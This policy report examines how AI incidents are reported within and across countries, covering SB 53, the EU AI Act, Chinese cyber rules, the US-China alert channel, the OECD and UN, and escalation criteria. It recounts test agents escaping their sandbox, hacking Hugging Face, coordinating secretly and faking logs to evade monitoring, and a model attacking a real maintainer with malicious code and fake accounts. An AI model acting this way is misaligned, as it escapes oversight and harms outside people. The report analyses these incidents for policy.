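New York's office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk, and Cal OES can do the same in California, even if reports made under those rules never go to California. Reports would then go directly to the federal government, which conducts American foreign policy. But the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states are still adding their own. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

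### The European Union

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties, and both depend on the term "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is broader than California's in that a single death is enough, even if the developer never lost control of the model. But the harm must have happened, so a near miss usually falls outside it.

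Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". Since August 2025 these providers have had to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not fine providers for failing to report as required.

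The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory should send its first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It should then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

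Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The provider reports an incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. The original text applied this duty from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will cover few systems until those rules take effect.

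Suppose they have, and an AI system helping to run the Belgian grid malfunctions and wrecks several transformers. The provider has two days to tell the Belgian authority. Belgium must then notify the Commission immediately, through the rapid exchange system that member states already use for dangerous products. Officials in France and the Netherlands can then learn of the fault and check whether their own grids use the same software. Britain buys electricity from Belgium through an undersea cable, but it has not been part of that system since leaving the EU.

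Article 78 determines what Belgium may tell Britain. Officials who handle reports must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security, but they keep their existing powers and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. Belgium could therefore publish a warning about the fault without revealing the provider's secrets. Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of countries outside the EU, if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

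This is the only clause in any of these laws that explicitly permits sending a confidential AI report to another government. It does not require anyone to send one, and it may not cover the organisations most interested in the reports. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models but do not regulate anyone, and an international organisation is not a foreign country's regulator. A cautious lawyer in Brussels might conclude that none of them can receive a confidential report under this clause, even with a confidentiality arrangement in place.

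### China

China has no single law on AI incidents. A national emergency plan from early 2025 mentions AI security, but the most specific reporting duty comes from cybersecurity incident rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in September 2025. Since 1 November 2025, these rules have applied to anyone operating a network in China. They cover damage to networks, systems or data, whether caused by an attack, a software fault or something else. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers could therefore trigger a report, usually from that company, but a model that deceives its developer without damaging anything would not.

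China's deadlines are much shorter than those in Europe or America. The rules sort incidents into four grades, and all but the lowest require a rapid report. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the agency that oversees their sector. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. If the incident is in the top two grades, that office has another hour to tell the CAC in Beijing.

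Under these rules, reports go up through the Chinese government, with no step for telling other countries. Other laws discourage companies from telling them directly. Rules from 2021 prohibit passing information about an undisclosed software vulnerability to organisations or individuals abroad, other than the product's maker. The Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency.

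The Chinese government remains free to notify other countries. Fast reporting to Beijing would have helped in the first days after the Songhua River spill, but it would have done less to shorten the eight days Beijing then took to inform the United Nations.

### One company, several reports

Several governments can receive reports of the same incident without sharing them, because a company that operates in many places may have to report in each. A Californian developer whose model caused a death in Germany might have to report it to both Cal OES and the AI Office. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

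Parallel reporting avoids some diplomatic awkwardness because no government has to expose another's companies. But each authority receives only what its own law requires, and may not know what the others have read. Most governments have no such law and receive nothing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were legally binding. Reporting duties mostly came from older rules for other industries, so they fell on the businesses using an AI system rather than the company that built the model.

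A bank in such a country might have to tell its regulator that an AI system had failed. But the system's foreign developer would have no duty to report the fault to that regulator, even if it knew of the same fault at fifty other banks.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps without constant supervision. Some of them exploited a software flaw, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. The table shows how information about the incident passed from one party to the next.

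| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| July | Hugging Face detects and stops an intrusion; days later OpenAI connects it to its own testing and tells the public |
| July–August | Anthropic searches its own records and finds three cases of unauthorised access |
| 10 August | Cal OES tells state legislators that the hack was not reportable under SB 53 |
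| Late August | METR and Redwood Research publish an outside investigation |
| September | Reuters links OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident involving a German website |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI and reveals that the company has told it of more than 80 losses of control |

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, according to KQED. A Swedish nuclear plant likewise raised the alarm about Chernobyl, but OpenAI, unlike the Soviet Union, then identified itself without waiting for a government to ask.

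The fullest outside account came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, working with the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought it more likely that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, although news reports often said they wanted to steal the answers.

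OpenAI gave the investigators access but limited what they could examine. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Their work is strong evidence of what the agents did in those days, but it cannot establish whether OpenAI should have raised the alarm weeks earlier.

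Cal OES did not think SB 53 required a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company. The category for loss of control did not apply because nobody had died or been injured.

It is less clear whether the incident falls under the category for deception. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, and this one was meant to measure hacking skill, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of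 mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, which is a harder condition to satisfy. A company could argue in good faith that this break-in did not, and SB 53 leaves that first judgment to the company.

An incident can also fall outside SB 53 because the model involved does not meet the law's training thresholds. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that no company's models had met the thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the committee that one of the models in the company's three incidents was not a frontier model. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with such models. Gomez and colleagues also criticise the law for leaving out near misses.

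The attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned more by investigating. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which summarises a Politico story, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". His lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, then refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the lawsuit also says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that the state was singling it out for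 a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

A court has yet to test these allegations, but the complaint made the figure of 80 public, so foreign officials could read it too. A confidential SB 53 report about the same events would have stayed within American government offices, at least until the yearly summary. California's most informative disclosure about AI incidents in 2026 therefore came from a dispute with a developer rather than from the state's reporting system.

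### Did any foreign government receive a formal report?

Neither Mission Local nor Smalley mentions a formal notification about Hugging Face to a foreign government or an international body. Such a message would normally be confidential, so one may still have been sent. The closest public statement came from John Lindsay of OpenAI, who said at the August hearing that the company had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with government institutes (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The automatic transcript garbles the institutes' names, but he evidently meant the American CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

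OpenAI therefore probably told a British official something the newspapers had not printed. But Lindsay described lessons that OpenAI shared after the event, voluntarily and on its own terms. He did not say when the company first contacted the institutes, or whether it told them about the other losses of control that California later counted.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But Article 55 applies to models placed on the EU market, and Lindsay said that the models in the test included a prototype for internal use only. If released models also took part in the attack, the case for a report is stronger. OpenAI might still argue that the intrusion caused none of the harms that the Act counts as a serious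 incident. Either way, the Commission could not fine anyone under this article until August.

Notification is a more pressing question in the German case because the victim was abroad. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local describes the incident as previously undisclosed and says that SB 53 did not cover it. OpenAI may have told the website's owner or the German authorities privately. If it did not, Germany learned of an accident on German servers from a news agency about four months after it happened.

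The information spread further through publicity than through any law. Guru told the California hearing that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. According to Guru, a contractor had left an internet connection open, although the model had been told it had no internet access. Anthropic halted the tests and notified the organisations. Meta also disclosed its own incidents. A confidential report to Cal OES could not have prompted Anthropic's search unless someone had passed it on, and SB 53 has no provision for warning other developers.

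The drawback is that companies choose what to publish. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the state's SB 53, which the company had opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to go beyond reporting, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

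### The UK institute's own incident

In the other July incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with an internet connection and with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

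It published an account the same month. Schwab and colleagues cite its count of nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten test runs. The UK AI Security Institute published a fuller study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), in October. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Anthropic published its own assessment that month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

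No formal notification of this incident to a regulator or another government appears to be public. The British government knew about it without a report because its own staff were running the test. Anthropic probably did not have to report it to California, because SB 53 covers deception aimed at the developer, whereas here the model deceived a stranger and nobody was hurt. The event would also be hard to classify as a "serious incident" under the EU's definition if the institute is right that there was no harm.

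The British institute caused the incident, investigated it and decided what to tell the public. Rospotrebnadzor was in a similar position in Irkutsk, where it answered WHO's questions about a laboratory it owned. The British institute published evidence that embarrassed both itself and Anthropic, whose model it was testing, and Anthropic's assessment gave readers a second account to compare with the first. But Anthropic had its own reputation to protect, and no outside body had the right to demand the test records from either organisation.

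## Which international channels for AI incidents exist?

No international body is responsible for collecting confidential reports of AI incidents and warning other countries. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how. The international organisations that work on AI collect news stories, company questionnaires or research instead of confidential reports. Governments have better channels for cyber incidents and could already use them for some AI incidents.

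| Channel | Takes confidential incident reports? | Can check them? | Can issue a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | Yes, from one government to the other | No public procedure | Only to the other government |
| OECD incident monitor | No, it uses news articles | No | No, but its database is public |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting | No, companies describe their practices in public | No | No |
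| Network of AI safety institutes | Informally at most | Yes, if a developer gives access | No agreed procedure |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | No |
| UN directory of cyber contacts | Yes, between governments | Governments can question each other | Between governments |
| EU cyber incident rules | Yes | Yes, through national authorities | To other member states and the public |

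### What the United States and China agreed

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American trade representative said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject China has most consistently wanted to reopen. Bessent did not explain how the system would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*), and China did not say at first whether it accepted.

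It accepted within the week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the channel one sentence, in a list that also covers tariffs and the lease of two giant pandas. The two countries agree "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) has almost the same sentence, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The American text differs mainly in using "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

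Both texts also announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. Separately, the two countries' armed forces promised a memorandum on crisis communication. Neither government has said whether the AI channel will be connected to the military one.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he described each government notifying the other about incidents involving its own models. If that is the rule, the duty to warn depends on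 which country the model comes from. China would have to report a Chinese model that ran out of control on a server in Texas, even if American officials learned of it first.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on the security risks of AI (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

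Neither Xi nor Bessent mentioned the incident channel in their reported remarks, so those remarks don't show that it had begun to operate. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### What the two governments have not said

The published terms leave out almost everything an official would need to use the channel. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give. By mid-November, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. They have published no deadline, and no requirement to tell third countries or the public.

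The trigger is missing partly because the whole field lacks one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) found no working criteria anywhere for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling. The terms "serious" and "national security event" leave that decision to whoever is on duty, and concern about a large American company's share price may also influence that person.

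Suppose an American developer is testing AI agents, and late on a Saturday one of them breaks into the computers that schedule the cranes at a Chinese port, and containers stop moving. On Sunday morning the developer realizes that its agent is responsible. No public document specifies whether a stalled port is serious enough to report, which office in Washington the developer should call, who would answer in Beijing on a Sunday, or within how many hours the message must be sent.

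Chinese engineers, meanwhile, see an intrusion from American servers, and their superiors have to decide whether it is an attack. A short message explaining that the agent escaped from a test, and how to shut it out, could prevent a dangerous mistake. Christopher LaRoche makes a similar point in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, arguing that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side may misread a technical event as an attack. But Beijing would also have to believe the message. A government that had attacked the port deliberately could send the same one, and the agreement as published gives Beijing no way to check whether it is true.

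If the agent had also reached a port in South Korea, neither the American nor the Chinese statement would require anyone to tell Seoul. The victims of AI incidents are often in countries outside the arrangement. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A prompt warning would have been more useful to Australia than to China, but Australia is not part of the channel.

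Another weakness is that a government can only pass on what it knows. China requires rapid reporting of cyber incidents, but the US has no federal equivalent for AI, so its government would depend on companies reporting voluntarily or on California forwarding the reports it receives. If the US-China channel had existed in July, the US government might have had no official report of the Hugging Face break-in to send, and Chinese officials would have read about it in the news.

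Stanciuc cites a report by the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* that American officials planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Neither government's summary of the summit includes this plan. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was the missing element, and asked whether the two governments would use the channel effectively once they had it.

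The two governments have some reason to agree on a notification system first and fill in the details later. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not trust each other. Even a list of names and telephone numbers would save time in the port example. But Sun lists contact points, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures among the things that would make the system useful, and the governments have announced none of these.

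### The IAPS design

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American policy institute, had worked on a more detailed plan before the September agreement. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh published provisional recommendations in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary, bilateral channel run by civilians. It would carry only technical facts about an incident, and neither side would use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy.

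Their definition of an incident is narrower than "serious". It covers a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, and which endangers life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance. The stalled port might qualify, but the Hugging Face break-in probably would not, because the company stopped the intrusion and no large-scale response was needed. A channel with this threshold would miss many of the near misses from which the other country's developers could learn.

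Elmgren and Koh propose regular exchanges outside emergencies to make up for some of this. These would mainly keep the channel working, so that a crisis is not the first time it is used. In EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, likewise predicted a modest start, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

One proposal for a US-China channel would have the State Department run the American end, with technical support from CAISI. The State Department already runs the American side of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms-control notices with Moscow. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from the main American laboratories before release. The Chinese end could be either the foreign ministry working with China's cyberspace regulator (the CAC) or the CAC alone.

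The choice of host matters because the CAC already receives China's most serious cyber incident reports. A channel that ended there could connect an American warning to people who know what is happening on Chinese networks, while a foreign ministry would have to ask them. In the United States, Bessent's Treasury has led the talks, although it neither tests models nor handles AI incidents. It may hand the channel to another department, but the government has not said so.

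Elmgren and Koh leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms. This keeps arguments about espionage from taking over the channel, but it assumes that officials can tell an accident from an attack. In the port example, only the Americans know at first which it was. The exclusion works reasonably well if the sender applies it, because a developer usually knows whether it was running a test, but badly if the receiver refuses to talk until it has decided who was at fault.

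The voluntary design involves a similar trade-off. It is easy to set up, and a government will more readily join an arrangement it cannot breach. But a government that expects embarrassment from an AI accident could say nothing without breaking any rule under the IAPS design. Elmgren and Koh rely instead on both sides fearing the same dangers. They note that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and AI risk specialists in China, and that Xi has called for emergency systems for a technological loss of control. They acknowledge that China has sought concessions in exchange for taking part in such mechanisms.

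They accept that neither country has good enough domestic reporting to supply the channel properly. But they argue that the governments should start on both at once, because the channel will also take time to build. This seems right, since a contact list does not require a federal reporting law, but the channel could exist for some years with few reports to share.

### Do hotlines get answered?

The idea of a direct line between rivals comes from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington had to give urgent messages to a telegraph company's messenger. The two governments set up a hotline the following year because ordinary diplomacy had proved too slow for the nuclear age, according to the American security law publication Lawfare in an article on a possible AI hotline.

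The American record with China is worse, and Elmgren and Koh set out the main cases:

| Year | Event | What happened on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline go unanswered |
| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | Calls on the same hotline go unanswered |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | China leaves the defence line dormant and cancels other military talks |
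| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | China leaves the defence line dormant |

The first case most resembles an AI accident. The United States said it had bombed the embassy by mistake and wanted to explain, but China did not answer the call. A government whose runaway AI agent had just damaged a Chinese port would be in the same position. The channel is most likely to fail in the first hours of an incident that has already hurt someone, when an explanation would be most useful.

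China had political reasons for not answering, so better equipment would not have helped. Refusing a call showed anger, and answering might have looked like accepting the American version of events. Elmgren and Koh think military lines are especially prone to being refused for such reasons, so they want civilian hosts. The evidence for that is mixed, because the hotline that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 connected political leaders rather than armed forces. A line between technical offices might attract less attention from politicians, but nobody has tried one for AI between China and the United States.

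Procedural problems are easier to fix. The defence line needs 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, according to Elmgren and Koh, and it connects generals, who may not understand what an AI developer is telling them. A channel that worked only when relations were calm would still be an improvement, because some incidents happen at calm times. The four failures are also a biased sample, because newspapers report unanswered calls but seldom cover routine exchanges that clear up a misunderstanding.

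Another IAPS paper, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is more hopeful about regular meetings. It recommends standing talks informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. The maritime talks have been only a partial success, because China cancelled them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until 2024. But they survived, and officers who meet every year at least know whom to contact on the other side.

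### The OECD and the G7

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, does the most international work on recording AI incidents. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which opened in 2023, uses software to find news articles about harm from AI and group those that describe the same event. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the monitor also covers near misses.

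The monitor depends entirely on the press. A confidential report to California's emergency office or the EU's AI Office cannot appear in it unless a journalist finds out. Unlike WHO, the OECD does not ask a government or a company to confirm what the press has reported. It also does not send its entries to officials as a warning, so they have to check the website themselves.

The monitor is still useful for seeing patterns, such as a rise in reports of fraud with cloned voices. But its counts also rise when journalists become more interested in AI. It may miss an accident inside a laboratory or in a country where journalists are afraid to report it.

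The OECD also published a common format for incident reports in February 2025. The framework has 29 criteria in eight groups. They cover basic details (such as the date and a description), the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, and the data, model and task involved. Only a few are compulsory, so a regulator can file a short first report and add to it later.

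California and the EU define reportable incidents differently, so an official who received reports from both might struggle to tell whether they described the same event. If both authorities used a shared format, a computer could match the reports. The European Commission has said it wants its serious-incident reporting to fit with the OECD's work, and Elmgren and Koh suggest the OECD framework as a basis for messages between the US and Chinese governments. But the OECD created no duty to send the completed form anywhere, and it has no office to receive it.

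The Group of Seven (G7) has a reporting scheme that sounds closer to an incident system. In 2023 its members agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima Process, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a way for companies to report how they follow it. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took part in the first round.

Companies report on their own practices by answering a questionnaire on matters such as how they assess risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The code asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents with governments and others, but a company can satisfy the questionnaire by describing its procedure for doing so, without disclosing any incidents. The OECD does not audit the answers. Companies update them about once a year, which is too infrequent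 for them to serve as warnings. The answers could help after an accident if a company had publicly promised to notify those affected and then failed to do so.

### The safety institutes

The network of government AI safety institutes has the right expertise. Ten members founded it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the network's work more accurately, since members test models together and compare methods.

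When governments first announced plans for the network in Seoul in May 2024, Britain said that co-operation could include monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. The network has not become a reporting system. It is not based on a treaty and has no power over developers. Members can tell one another about an incident, but they have not published a procedure for deciding when they should.

Individual institutes do receive information, such as OpenAI's lessons about safe testing. An engineer in London who hears such a lesson could call a colleague in Tokyo, but she may not be allowed to, because companies usually share unreleased models and internal findings on condition of confidentiality. She would probably need the company's permission, and a company that had agreed to brief two friendly governments might not want to brief ten.

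The institutes are much better at checking reports. They can replay an incident with details changed, as the British institute did with its own incident. No other body in this section could do that with an incident reported by a developer. An institute could therefore test a claim such as "the model acted this way only because of a faulty instruction", which an official with only a written report would have to take on trust.

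But to run the test, the institute needs access to the model, preferably the same version, and often to the developer's records of the incident. If a developer refuses to share these, the network cannot demand them. An institute can learn something from a publicly available model, but little about a prototype that the company has never shared.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It reviews existing research and writes an annual summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

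The resolution gives neither body a procedure for receiving a confidential incident report, questioning a government about one or issuing an alert. The Panel resembles the scientific bodies that assess climate research, and its members could draw on published studies of incidents. Governments might learn from its annual report that agents often escape from tests, but the report is too infrequent to alert Germany if an agent had taken over a German website the week before.

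The UN's advantage is its broad membership. Most of the world's governments have no AI institute and no seat at the OECD, but their officials can attend the Dialogue and could ask there for an international contact point for AI incidents. The United States would probably resist. It voted against the Panel's membership in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved it 117 to 2, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that his view has not softened.

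### Borrowing the channels for cyber incidents

Governments can report some AI incidents through channels they built for other purposes. An AI agent breaking into a computer is a cyber incident, whatever its developer intended, and officials have had years to work out how to notify each other of cyber incidents.

The widest such channel is the UN's directory of contact points for cyber incidents, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state names a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both, and more than 110 had done so by 2025. If investigators in one country trace an attack to servers in another, they can look up whom to contact there. The UN's disarmament office keeps the list up to date and tests whether the contacts respond. States send messages directly to each other, and the office does not read or judge them.

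An American official could have used the directory to warn Germany in confidence about the hijacked German website, and the German contact could have replied with questions. The two countries that needed a state-only alert would have had one without a new treaty. But the American would not have been obliged to write, nor the German to reply, and the American would first have had to learn of the incident from OpenAI.

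The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 goes much further. Organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health must report significant cyber incidents to a national authority or response team. They send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notice. An incident can be significant if it could have caused severe disruption, even if it did not. Organisations may also report near misses voluntarily.

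If an incident affects other member states, the national team must tell them and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, without undue delay, while protecting the reporting organisation's commercial interests. If people need to know about an incident to prevent it or deal with it, the team or authority can inform the public or make the organisation do so. It must consult the organisation first, but the organisation has no veto. This is the only arrangement in this section that combines compulsory confidential reporting with a duty to warn other governments and a power to warn the public.

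NIS2 also allows national response teams to co-operate and exchange information with their counterparts outside the EU. In the Belgian grid example, the AI Act allowed confidential sharing only with foreign regulators. But the grid operator would probably have to report the same failure under NIS2, because it disrupted an essential service, and the Belgian response team could then warn the British one. These teams already use colour labels that show how far a recipient may pass a message on.

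A newer law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required software makers since 11 September 2026 to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The report goes through a shared EU platform, which normally passes it to response teams in every member state where the product is on sale. OpenAI's agents got out of their test by exploiting a software flaw, so a similar escape today might trigger a report from the maker of the flawed product. However, the law refers to exploitation by a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether that describes an AI agent that was trying to do well in a test.

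The larger problem with cyber channels is that those who must report an incident may not realise that the intruder was an AI agent. The duty to report usually falls on the organisation that was breached or on the maker of the software the intruder exploited. An early report from Hugging Face would have described an unusually active hacker. Other governments would have learned which vulnerabilities to fix, but not that a developer had lost control of hundreds of agents.

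Some of the events that most worry AI researchers would not enter these channels. A model could deceive its developer during training, or secretly underperform on a safety test, without breaking into any system or interrupting any service. A cyber response team would then have no incident to record, and only the developer would have anything to report.

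## What international alert systems for AI have been proposed?

Researchers have proposed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and several kinds of institution to relay the reports. The criteria are much more detailed than the plans for institutions. Gomez and colleagues looked for working criteria, found none, and published eight of their own in April 2026, but did not specify who would apply them. The plans for institutions range from a short reporting scheme for the United States and China to a global treaty.

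### The eight criteria

The team comes from a research taskforce run by Arcadia Impact and from The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. They compared SB 53, the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice with incident rules from fields such as health, nuclear safety and banking, and turned the results into a flowchart. An official answers the flowchart's questions in order until one settles the outcome.

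| Criterion | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Continue | Discard |
| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the group as one incident | Assess it alone |
| 5. Is there harm in a recognised category, and is it severe? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6. Does cross-border spread need an international response? | Escalate or alert | Continue |
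| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that others may share? | Alert | Discard |

Escalating an incident means calling for countries to act together. An alert is for cases where other countries or developers need information or help, but not a joint response. Discarding an incident means only that it needs no international action. The flowchart does not distinguish alerts sent only to states from public ones, so an alert might go to governments, AI developers or everyone.

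Criterion 1 is deliberately easy to meet. The official records high, medium or low confidence that AI contributed, and keeps a doubtful case open while someone looks for evidence. Other reporting systems already allow action before the cause is clear. A health ministry can notify WHO before it knows what is making people ill. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in the financial sector, a bank does not need to know who was behind an incident to report it.

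Criterion 3 comes most directly from the health rules, under which a single case of smallpox or SARS is always notifiable. Gomez and colleagues list three AI events that an official should escalate before anyone has confirmed harm:

- an AI system has given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a model that could significantly help wrongdoers, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained;
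- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or a network of agents.

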